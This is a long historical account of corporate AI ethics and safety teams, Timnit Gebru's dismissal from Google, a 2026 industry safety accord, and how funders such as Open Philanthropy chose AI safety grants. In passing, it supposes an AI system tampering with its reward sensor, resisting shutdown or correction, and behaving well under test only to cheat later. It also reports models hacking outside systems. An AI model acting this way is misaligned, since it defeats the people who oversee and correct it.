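Microsoft's FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) group was part of the company's research lab in New York. Its members included Kate Crawford and Solon Barocas. Like DeepMind's safety team, it could publish research but had no veto, though publishing sometimes led to changes. Timnit Gebru was a postdoctoral researcher in the group when she and Joy Buolamwini tested facial analysis software from Microsoft and two other companies. Microsoft's program misjudged the sex of 21% of darker-skinned women but made no errors on lighter-skinned men. After these results became public, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%.

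By 2017 Microsoft also had the Aether committee, which advised its most senior executives and was chaired by Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned AAAI's 2009 panel. Aether was one of the few company bodies to cover both subjects, with working groups on bias and fairness and on reliability and safety. It also came closest to having a veto. In April 2018 Horvitz said that Microsoft had given up "significant sales" on the committee's advice and had attached conditions to other sales, such as a ban on using the product for facial recognition. He did not name the customers, so the claim is hard to check. In 2019 Microsoft made a new Office of Responsible AI responsible for writing and enforcing rules, and Aether continued to advise.

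Horvitz also helped start the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced in September 2016. Its programme covered "safety-critical AI" as well as fairness, transparency and jobs. It brought together a wider range of people than most of the conferences did. Its board soon included Dario Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union, and in 2017 Bostrom's institute and the civil rights technology group Upturn joined.

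The partnership could make recommendations to its members but could not enforce them. In 2019 it advised American courts not to rely on risk-assessment tools alone when deciding whether to detain people. The advice applied to programs like COMPAS, which none of the founding companies sold. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes, but the partnership continued.

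### Google's Ethical AI team and its external council

Margaret Mitchell started Google's Ethical AI team in the company's research division, and Gebru joined her as co-leader in 2018. They answered to research managers under Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI. Their best-known product was the "model card", a short document that describes an AI model's purpose, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. Google and many other companies adopted the idea. A company can still sell a system whose model card shows that it works badly for some users.

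In June 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google published AI principles. The following March it announced an external council of eight people to advise on issues such as facial recognition and fairness. One member was Joanna Bryson, who had taken part in a 2013 argument in Beijing about existential threats. Another was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. One member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

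### Safety at OpenAI

OpenAI's founding mission was to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, so safety researchers there did not have to explain why their subject mattered. Amodei joined in 2016 to lead the safety team and later became vice-president of research. Some of the people most worried about powerful AI were therefore also building it. This gave them more influence over what the company made than Mitchell and Gebru had at Google, but it also gave them a stake in the success of the technology they were checking.

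The clearest case of restraint came in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2. OpenAI said it feared fake news, impersonation and spam, all near-term harms. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The company's leaders made the decision and involved both policy staff and safety researchers. OpenAI never publicly gave the safety team the right to block a release.

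### What people in ethics jobs reported

Two interview studies describe this work. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at companies that had more than 1,000 employees and a base or large office in California. Most were team leaders with some responsibility for ethics. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The 25 included four machine learning workers with no such role, whom the researchers interviewed to learn how others saw the ethics teams.

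Most of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees attributed their jobs to outside pressure after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in elections. They disagreed about where the jobs belonged. Ethics overlapped with law, safety, content moderation and product design, and an ethics officer might report to a technical chief or to the company's lawyer. What the interviewees could do was shaped by three common industry beliefs, which were that its people were the most able, that social problems had technical solutions, and that the market would reward the best solutions. The belief about the market constrained them most directly. One research leader explained that colleagues would ignore a process that slowed them down without adding value, "because they don't have to".

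Ali and colleagues found that most product teams were friendly to ethics workers, but problems arose when an ethics recommendation might delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics workers usually had no authority to demand changes. Many teams consulted them only after training a model, when changes were expensive. Several interviewees had better experiences when a team came to them at the design stage. One worker, whom the study calls Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product".

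Companies also judged staff by numbers such as revenue and monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on users' attention had to show that slowing its product down would save more money than it lost, and never saw strong enough evidence. Engineers who received a tool for measuring fairness wanted to know what score they had to reach, but neither the law nor the research specified one. The same intern had three bosses in three months, and such frequent reorganisations did further damage because people without formal power depended on personal relationships.

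One senior manager had never consulted his company's fairness team and said that fairness problems rarely arose, though academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

The samples are small and may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. One of the four researchers worked at Google. Both studies nevertheless found that ethics staff had to persuade people whom the company paid to do something else. Neither study compared ethics staff with technical safety teams, so the interviews cannot show that safety researchers had more power.

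Some interviewees also described personal risk. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become the whistle-blower, without protection, if a product went wrong. Others thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Many of these interviewees cited Timnit Gebru as an example.

### Gebru's dismissal and "Stochastic Parrots"

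In the autumn of 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and her student Angelina McMillan-Major. The paper asked whether language models were becoming too big. It argued that training them used a great deal of energy, and that people who gained little from them would suffer much of the resulting climate change. Text from the internet over-represents people who write a lot online, and the data sets had grown too large to document properly. The paper also warned that readers see meaning in a model's fluent text even though none was intended, which makes such text useful for spreading extremism and falsehood. It recommended considering the costs, and choosing and documenting data carefully, before training a model.

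In November a Google vice-president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru replied that she wanted to know who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said, and that if Google refused she would work out a date for her departure. She also wrote to an internal group for women and their allies, complaining that Google had silenced her and that its diversity programmes achieved nothing. On 2 December Kacholia wrote that Google could not meet the conditions and was accepting Gebru's resignation. She added that Gebru's employment would end at once because parts of the message to the group were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

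Platformer, a technology newsletter, published Gebru's message to the group and an email in which Dean gave Google's account. According to Dean, the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. He wrote that the paper ignored relevant research, including work on making large models more efficient and less biased. He described Gebru's departure as a resignation that the company respected.

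Gebru said she had not resigned. Members of her team replied to Dean that nearly half of Google's research papers went to reviewers with a day's notice or less. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter supporting her.

Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions and that Google refused them. She had proposed to discuss a leaving date, but Google chose one for her and gave her conduct as the reason. That is much closer to a dismissal than a resignation. Dean's complaint about timing is also weak if Google seldom enforced the rule.

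His scientific complaint had more merit. The paper repeated an estimate that one method of designing and training a language model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In April 2021 David Patterson, Dean and other researchers calculated that Google's actual search for that design had emitted about 3 tonnes, because it had used a smaller model and more efficient equipment than the outside estimate assumed. But Gebru and her co-authors could not have cited a calculation that appeared months later. A wrong figure is also normally a reason to ask for a correction. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper, and the conference published it in March 2021.

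Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused, but not for the decision. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship, and Google said it would enlarge its responsible AI staff to 200. Gebru founded DAIR a year to the day after she left.

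Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, in the same month that Gebru left Google, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Their careers show a practical difference between the two kinds of expertise. Amodei's group knew how to build large language models and could start a company that sold them. Gebru, who mainly studied the problems with such models, went on to run a non-profit institute.

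### Were the posts public relations?

Critics had been calling corporate ethics "ethics washing" for some time, by analogy with greenwashing. In a December 2019 article in the Intercept, Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions. On this view, even sincere ethics staff could help companies avoid restrictions, because their presence suggested that the companies could regulate themselves.

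Some evidence from inside the industry supports the charge. Metcalf and colleagues often heard speakers at Silicon Valley events present ethics as a way to hold off government regulation. One engineer told them that, in some cases, "the appearance of effort matters more than results". DeepMind's secret board and Google's short-lived council brought their companies favourable attention before either body had visibly done anything.

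People in these jobs usually replied that their work was flawed but real. Metcalf and colleagues distinguished it from public relations because it aimed to change what companies did as well as what outsiders thought of them. Their interviewees were all critical of their own industry in some way and were trying to introduce procedures they thought necessary. One defended these as having "some flaws, but you know, at least it's something". A researcher in Ali and colleagues' study said her team would not have existed without some support from the company's leaders, though she thought it needed much more.

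The teams are also hard to judge by their public successes, because companies rarely announce products they decided not to launch. An ethics team that stops a bad idea early may leave no public trace. Horvitz's lost sales are a rare exception. But the same secrecy lets a company claim credit for restraint that nobody can confirm, and it leaves other companies with little to learn from.

Ali and colleagues thought "ethics washing" was too simple an explanation, because some recommendations did change products. Whether a recommendation succeeded depended heavily on who raised it and which manager heard it. Even if a company created a post for public relations, that may not explain everything the person in it achieved. How the company responded when the work became inconvenient is a better test than why it created the post, and Google's treatment of Gebru strongly supports the critics.

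### The ethics cuts of 2022 and 2023

The next test for ethics and safety jobs came when technology companies began to cut costs and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a race to sell language models.

| Team | Date | Size | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | About two dozen | Disbanded the team and said most members would do similar work elsewhere |
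| Twitter, machine learning ethics | November 2022 | 17 | Laid off all but one |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | 7, down from about 30 in 2020 | Laid off the remaining members |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Not published | Moved most members to generative AI products |

In 2021 Twitter's ethics team tested the program that cropped users' photographs and published evidence that the program favoured white faces over black ones and women over men. Twitter largely stopped using it. In 2022 Elon Musk bought the company and dismissed about half of its staff, including nearly all of the ethics team.

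Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which was separate from FATE and Aether, helped designers apply the company's principles to products. In October 2022, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, according to a meeting recording that Platformer obtained. Five months later, Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in a round of cuts that removed about 5% of its workforce.

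At both companies, the ethics teams lost a far larger share of their staff than the business as a whole, so general cost-cutting does not fully explain the losses. Ethics work can continue after a company loses a team, however. In May 2023, Microsoft said that nearly 350 of its employees worked on responsible AI, more than a third of them full-time. It is not clear from this figure whether any of them could delay a launch.

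### The end of the superalignment team

In July 2023, while companies were closing ethics teams, OpenAI announced a much more ambitious team for safety, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had earlier worked on safety at DeepMind. The "superalignment" team had four years to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured, and no ethics team had received a comparable promise.

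The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sources told *Fortune* that it never received close to the promised share. The team did research and had no authority over launches, so it could not have stopped a product even with the full share.

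Leike moved to Anthropic, where he continued the same research. Safety researchers with machine learning skills could usually find work at another laboratory, which made the setback less severe. But inside OpenAI, despite its mission statement about AGI, they had met the same difficulty that Ali and colleagues' interviewees described.

### The resignations and promises of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned after three years as a researcher at Anthropic, a company founded by people worried about safety at OpenAI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people saw his posts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger could evidently say this in public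 while leading a team there, whereas people in the ethics jobs were rarely so candid.

David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he had written the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years and thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safeguards. It had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though nobody reported a connection with Robinson's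 departure. Google had made a similar allegation against Mitchell.

The ethics workers of 2022 could have made Robinson's complaint about launches, and there was other evidence to support it. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

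On the same day, President Trump and six companies signed an agreement on how the companies would police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. Each company is to have controls that monitor its most advanced models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the problems they find have been fixed, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties.

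In December the six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a first board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

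Most people in this history had to persuade the product managers they were checking, so a direct line to the board would be an improvement. But the internal teams' stated job is still to check and report, and the published terms do not let them stop a launch. DeepMind's board showed that a promise of oversight is worth little when nobody outside can see it working, so the accord would also be easier to trust if the companies published the auditors' findings.

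The accord's controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and whether models behave as people intend. Mascellino's account of them does not mention discrimination. A company could apparently keep every promise in the accord without employing anyone to do the work that Gebru and Mitchell did at Google.

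## How funders of safety research chose their grants

Outside the companies, anyone who wanted to work on controlling advanced AI needed a grant, and before 2015 hardly any funder offered one. Elon Musk paid for the Future of Life Institute's grant competition that year, and Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made AI a priority in 2016. Both organizations published unusually full accounts of what they wanted and whom they trusted to judge it. These accounts also give some idea of what else the money might have paid for, which the distraction argument depends on.

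### The 2015 competition

Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, after the Puerto Rico conference. CSER (2015) announced that most of it would go to technical research on AI and the rest to work involving fields such as economics, law and policy. A week later the institute invited proposals for the first $6 million. According to Kumar's *Grants Timeline* (2016), applicants had until 1 March to send a short proposal, those who passed the first round had until 17 May to send a full one, and the institute named the winners on 1 July.

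The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) required projects to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. The institute gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to greatly exceed its abilities at the time. Work on a near-term problem could also get priority, but only if it was likely to be an important first step towards a long-term solution. The institute expected to spend very roughly half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education. Its example questions covered liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and jobs, but not discrimination. Someone who studied biased decisions could have applied, though the priority rule would have put them at a disadvantage.

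Reviewers screened the first proposals, outside experts confidentially assessed the full ones, and a panel of scientists ranked them. The institute kept the outside reviewers' names secret, but its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) describes the first-round reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors. They were to judge each proposal by its expected benefit per dollar, so a project that would probably fail could still win a grant if its success would matter enough.

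Demand far exceeded the budget. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reported more than 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. The institute therefore urged finalists to ask for less, telling them that a $250,000 project had a much better chance of funding than a $500,000 one, and that a $100,000 project had a better chance still.

*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced 37 winners and a total of about $7 million, which the institute later gave as $6.5 million. Three teams were to develop ways for a machine to learn what people want by watching their behaviour. Thomas Dietterich planned to study how a learning system can recognise a situation it was not prepared for. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems to explain their decisions to people. According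 to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, $1.5 million went to a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run, and $136,000 went to a study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control.

Other winners were much further from any existing product. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes a project about machines that redesign themselves. A careful machine would switch to a new version only after proving that the new version will act safely. If the new version also acts on proofs, the machine has to rely on the new version's proof system, which could prove any action "safe" if it were inconsistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that no sufficiently strong, consistent proof system can prove its own consistency. The researchers planned to write simple programs that used partial workarounds for this problem.

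### Open Philanthropy's share

Open Philanthropy, then still a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contributed $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) says its staff read first-round applications with the help of Dario Amodei, one of their technical advisers, and concluded that promising proposals would fail for lack of money. The institute also had to spend Musk's gift evenly over three years, so it could not use the whole budget if it funded any shorter projects. Open Philanthropy's money helped solve this.

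The contribution also gave Open Philanthropy some influence over the selection. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says that Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, probably because of his support, and four eventually won grants. About eight of the 37 winners would have missed the funding cutoff without the extra money.

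Many of the people involved knew each other. GiveWell disclosed that the institute's main contact for the grant was a friend and former colleague of one of its analysts, that another analyst had previously run MIRI, and that MIRI's current director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two others. Such ties were hard to avoid in a field this small, and outside reviewers offered some protection. But eight of the grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy thought these recipients might well have done similar work without the grants.

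The advice to keep budgets low may have done more harm than the friendships. Many of the projects Open Philanthropy looked at ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds, and GiveWell suspected small budgets were part of the reason. It also thought this might explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. This gap was significant because deep learning later produced the systems people now worry about most.

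By 2017 the grantees had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers. Open Philanthropy judged that six of the eight projects its money had saved were going fairly well. It had also become more worried that some researchers had relabeled their existing work as safety research, although the institute had said it would refuse such proposals.

### What the money might have funded instead

The institute wanted to fund research that nobody else would, and it told applicants that the projects it was looking for would generally be poor candidates for money from the National Science Foundation, DARPA or a company. If its reviewers followed this rule, the grant competition drew little money away from conventional science budgets. But near-term and long-term proposals competed with each other for the institute's grants, and the long-term ones had the advantage. The institute did not publish the rejected proposals,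 so outsiders cannot tell how many concerned present harms.

Open Philanthropy compared AI with its other causes, which included immigration and macroeconomic policy. The money it spent on AI safety would otherwise have been more likely to go to one of those causes than to an audit of court software. It also considered the social effects of AI, but ranked them lower.

### Karnofsky's case for AI

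Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, explained the decision in May 2016, the same month ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term covers more than AGI, since a system that could only read scientific papers and design experiments might qualify if it sped up research enough.

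He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He gave little weight to surveys, because he thought most respondents answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as close friends and admitted that they were not a representative sample. His estimate has still held up, since the latest Metaculus date for AGI falls within his 20 years.

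In a companion post, Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied Open Philanthropy's three tests for a cause.

**Importance.** Powerful AI might cause a global catastrophe through misuse or an accident in which a capable system pursued the wrong goal. Karnofsky thought the chance of such an accident was fairly low, but he weighted that chance by the damage it could do. A problem with a 10% chance of becoming relevant must be ten times as important as one that is certain to be relevant to rank equally, and he believed the stakes were higher than that.

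These risks were neglected. Only a few small organisations worked on them, most connected with effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning. Musk was the only other large private funder Karnofsky knew of, and he had turned his attention to OpenAI.

**Tractability** had been Karnofsky's main doubt. He had expected transformative AI to look so different from existing systems that early technical work would be useless. He changed his mind partly because it might arrive within 20 years, and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could already study. For example, DeepMind's Atari program learned to get high scores but could only press the game's controls. A more capable system with access to the wider world might alter the sensor that reported its score, then keep people from switching it off or correcting it. It might also behave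 well in every test, because it would have the opportunity to cheat only later.

Karnofsky ranked job losses and inequality lower because he expected them to develop gradually, which would give people time to respond. He also thought they were less likely to become a global catastrophe and were already getting somewhat more attention.

Karnofsky's argument works better for jobs, which economists and governments had studied for decades, than for biased decisions, which he didn't mention. Few researchers were studying bias in risk scores in 2016, so that work would have scored well on neglectedness. It was also easier to make progress on, since the scoring programs already existed. It would still have failed his test of importance, because he preferred work on the highest stakes and no error in a bail decision could threaten civilisation. Crawford would have rejected that preference.

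The claim about time to respond is also doubtful. People can respond to a gradual harm only if they notice it, and Broward County had used COMPAS for years before a reporter obtained the scores.

### The fear of losing researchers' respect

The funders knew that outsiders associated AI risk with science fiction. Kumar's announcement of the 2015 winners came out the same week as a new *Terminator* film. The announcement quoted Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, complaining that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". The Oxford Martin School's headline about "evil AI" is an example of the framing he had to contend with.

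Karnofsky worried more about what might follow from jokes than about the jokes themselves. He thought exaggerated press coverage could lead to premature regulation, and that AI researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk. He also feared that people would take the subject less seriously if a funder promoted research that leading scientists did not respect. These worries affected Open Philanthropy's choices in at least three ways.

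Open Philanthropy relied on technical experts to judge research. Karnofsky wrote that it would not have joined the 2015 competition if its own non-technical staff had had to pick the winners. It also looked for scientists who were well regarded in the field, and it was careful about publicity. Karnofsky hesitated to fund people to talk about the misuse of AI, because they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible. GiveWell had reasoned in 2015 that technical research was especially unlikely to provoke regulation and might even reduce the demand for it.

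Before committing itself, Open Philanthropy tried to find out how hostile AI researchers were. Over about two months it asked for 35 conversations with researchers it did not already know well, making a particular effort to reach sceptics, and held 25. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and most researchers seemed to support his plans.

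Open Philanthropy's conversations with researchers probably gave too favourable an impression. A few well-known researchers it suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, and those who talked may have been polite to a foundation that might one day fund them. Most of them had not thought much about the subject, so their support was shallow. Still, the conversations are evidence that the public rebuttals of 2014 and 2015 made the field look more hostile than it was.

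A year later the fear had eased. Daniel Dewey, who had been the institute's contact for the 2015 grant and now ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than expected. He preferred to get to know professors and students before funding them, because Open Philanthropy's interests were "a little bit unusual" and hard to explain in a written call for proposals. This reduced the risk of paying for relabelled work, but it favoured people Open Philanthropy's staff could already reach.

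### How fast safety spending grew

Sebastian Farquhar made the best early estimate of the field's size in a post for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which AI Impacts republished as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He counted the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligence.

| Year | Estimated spending | Increase on the year before |
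|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | – |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | 87% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 100% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | 60% |

Spending on AI safety nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016. In 2014, almost all of it came from MIRI and Bostrom's institute. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme, though most were tiny. MIRI, the largest technical group, had seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had about one each.

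Much of the growth in 2016 came from the competition. Farquhar assumed that its winners spent none of their money in 2015 and 37% of it in 2016. If he counted all of the grants, that 37% would be about $2.5 million, or roughly three-quarters of the year's increase.

The count leaves out anyone who studied verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than safety, and everyone working on near-term AI policy. It includes Veloso's work on explanations because the institute paid for it, but not similar work funded by ordinary science grants. Some of the growth may therefore reflect researchers who adopted the safety label. The estimate of company spending used a rough guess of $300,000 per researcher, and Farquhar warned that someone who left a non-profit for OpenAI might appear to cost about ten times as much without doing ten times the work. His forecast for 2017 excluded a new centre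 under Yoshua Bengio and the institute's next round of grants.

Karnofsky was right that the field was neglected. Even if the true figure for 2016 was several times higher, it was small compared with the industry's funding. OpenAI's founders alone had promised $1 billion.

### Berkeley, OpenAI and Georgetown

Open Philanthropy soon made grants that were larger than the whole field's budget had been.

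| Recipient | Date | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 years |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not stated |
| CHAI | January 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | 3 years |

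The renewals for the two university centres appear in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* and *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give their money through this foundation.

CHAI best fitted the plan to win over the mainstream. Its leader, Stuart Russell, had co-written a standard AI textbook, and Open Philanthropy considered him more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior academic it knew of. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety a recognised part of machine learning. It estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation. Russell already had some research money, including $340,000 from the 2015 competition,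 but Open Philanthropy understood that he would not start the centre without much more.

The OpenAI grant was far more controversial. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership in which it would give $10 million a year for three years towards OpenAI's general costs, and Karnofsky would join the board and help oversee safety. Open Philanthropy (2017) said the main benefit would come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived early, a laboratory that built it would have much more influence than any group that only studied the risks.

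Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat, which some people thought was cheap at 3% of the $1 billion promised to OpenAI. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell analyst, argued that if the grant meant so little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, namely Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A reader replied that the money might have mattered a good deal, because the $1 billion had only been promised. Hoffman thought that would be worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be expanding a company that made AI more dangerous.

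Personal ties made the decision harder to defend. Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. But Amodei had also helped form Karnofsky's estimate of when transformative AI might arrive, and that estimate was one of the reasons for the grant.

Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI, so counting the full $30 million as safety research is misleading. The partnership may have improved OpenAI's decisions, but that is very hard to show.

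CSET, a think tank on security and new technology, received the most. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million to start, less than two years after Dewey had admitted that the organisation was "not really sure" how to build a field of AI strategy. The three grants total about $102 million, though the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* gives $97 million for 2019 to 2021.

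The newspaper objected to CSET's closeness to government. Ben Buchanan, who directed its work on AI and cybersecurity, went to work for the government while Georgetown kept paying his salary, for which the government reimbursed the university every month. The arrangement gave a centre that depended on one donor a close link to policymakers, though the reimbursement meant that it did not amount to a donor paying an official.

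The same complaint reached a wider audience in October 2023, when Politico reported on Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the report, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. This supports the distraction argument better than Musk's competition does. Few people in a congressional office understand AI, so a donor who fears catastrophe and pays for one of them may affect which problems the office works on. The report did not show that the fellows had stopped any law on present harms.

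CHAI, an academic centre, received about $17.5 million of the $149 million in the table, or 12%. Although the funder began by stressing technical research, it spent much more on a policy institute and a company.

### Totals up to 2026

Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million for AI safety by the end of 2023, roughly 12% of all its grants. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

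The main funders of AI safety gave about $111 million in grants in 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $64 million, or 57% of the total, so its judgements about people and problems still mattered a great deal to anyone who needed a grant. A fund financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn gave $13 million. The National Science Foundation provided about $10 million, partly with Open Philanthropy's money, and OpenAI gave a similar amount to outside researchers.

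Dependence on a few donors also leaves projects vulnerable if one of those donors fails. Between February and August 2022, a fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave about $32 million to AI safety projects. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and many recipients had to return money.

Companies' own spending is harder to estimate. One estimate based on team sizes and salaries put it at about $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. It probably underestimated computing costs, and the companies are now much larger. Adding it to the grants for 2024 gives about $143 million, about 22 times Farquhar's figure for 2016. Spending therefore rose by an average of about 47% a year, half the rate of 2014 to 2016. The comparison is rough because Farquhar counted money when organisations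 spent it, while the later figure counts grants when funders awarded them.

Governments began funding safety research late, but with larger sums. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. This commitment, worth about $125 million, exceeded the total of all the grants counted for 2024, although it covered more than one year and paid for testing companies' models as well as research.

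The largest potential funder is now the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion on paper, and promised to spend $25 billion, partly on technical ways to make AI safer. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, an early round of $40.5 million went to charities working on civic engagement and job training, and the head of another foundation called it "an embarrassingly small amount". If the foundation spent 1% of the promised $25 billion on safety research in a year, it would spend $250 million, more than twice what all the main funders gave in 2024.

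## Money for ethics research, and how it compares

People who studied present harms mostly had donors of their own. Five donors announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund on 10 January 2017, two months before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The fund had $27 million to bring social scientists, lawyers and philosophers into the development of AI.

### The 2017 fund

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, promised $10 million, according to Omidyar Network (2017). Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, also promised $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism and American cities, promised $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta added $1 million each.

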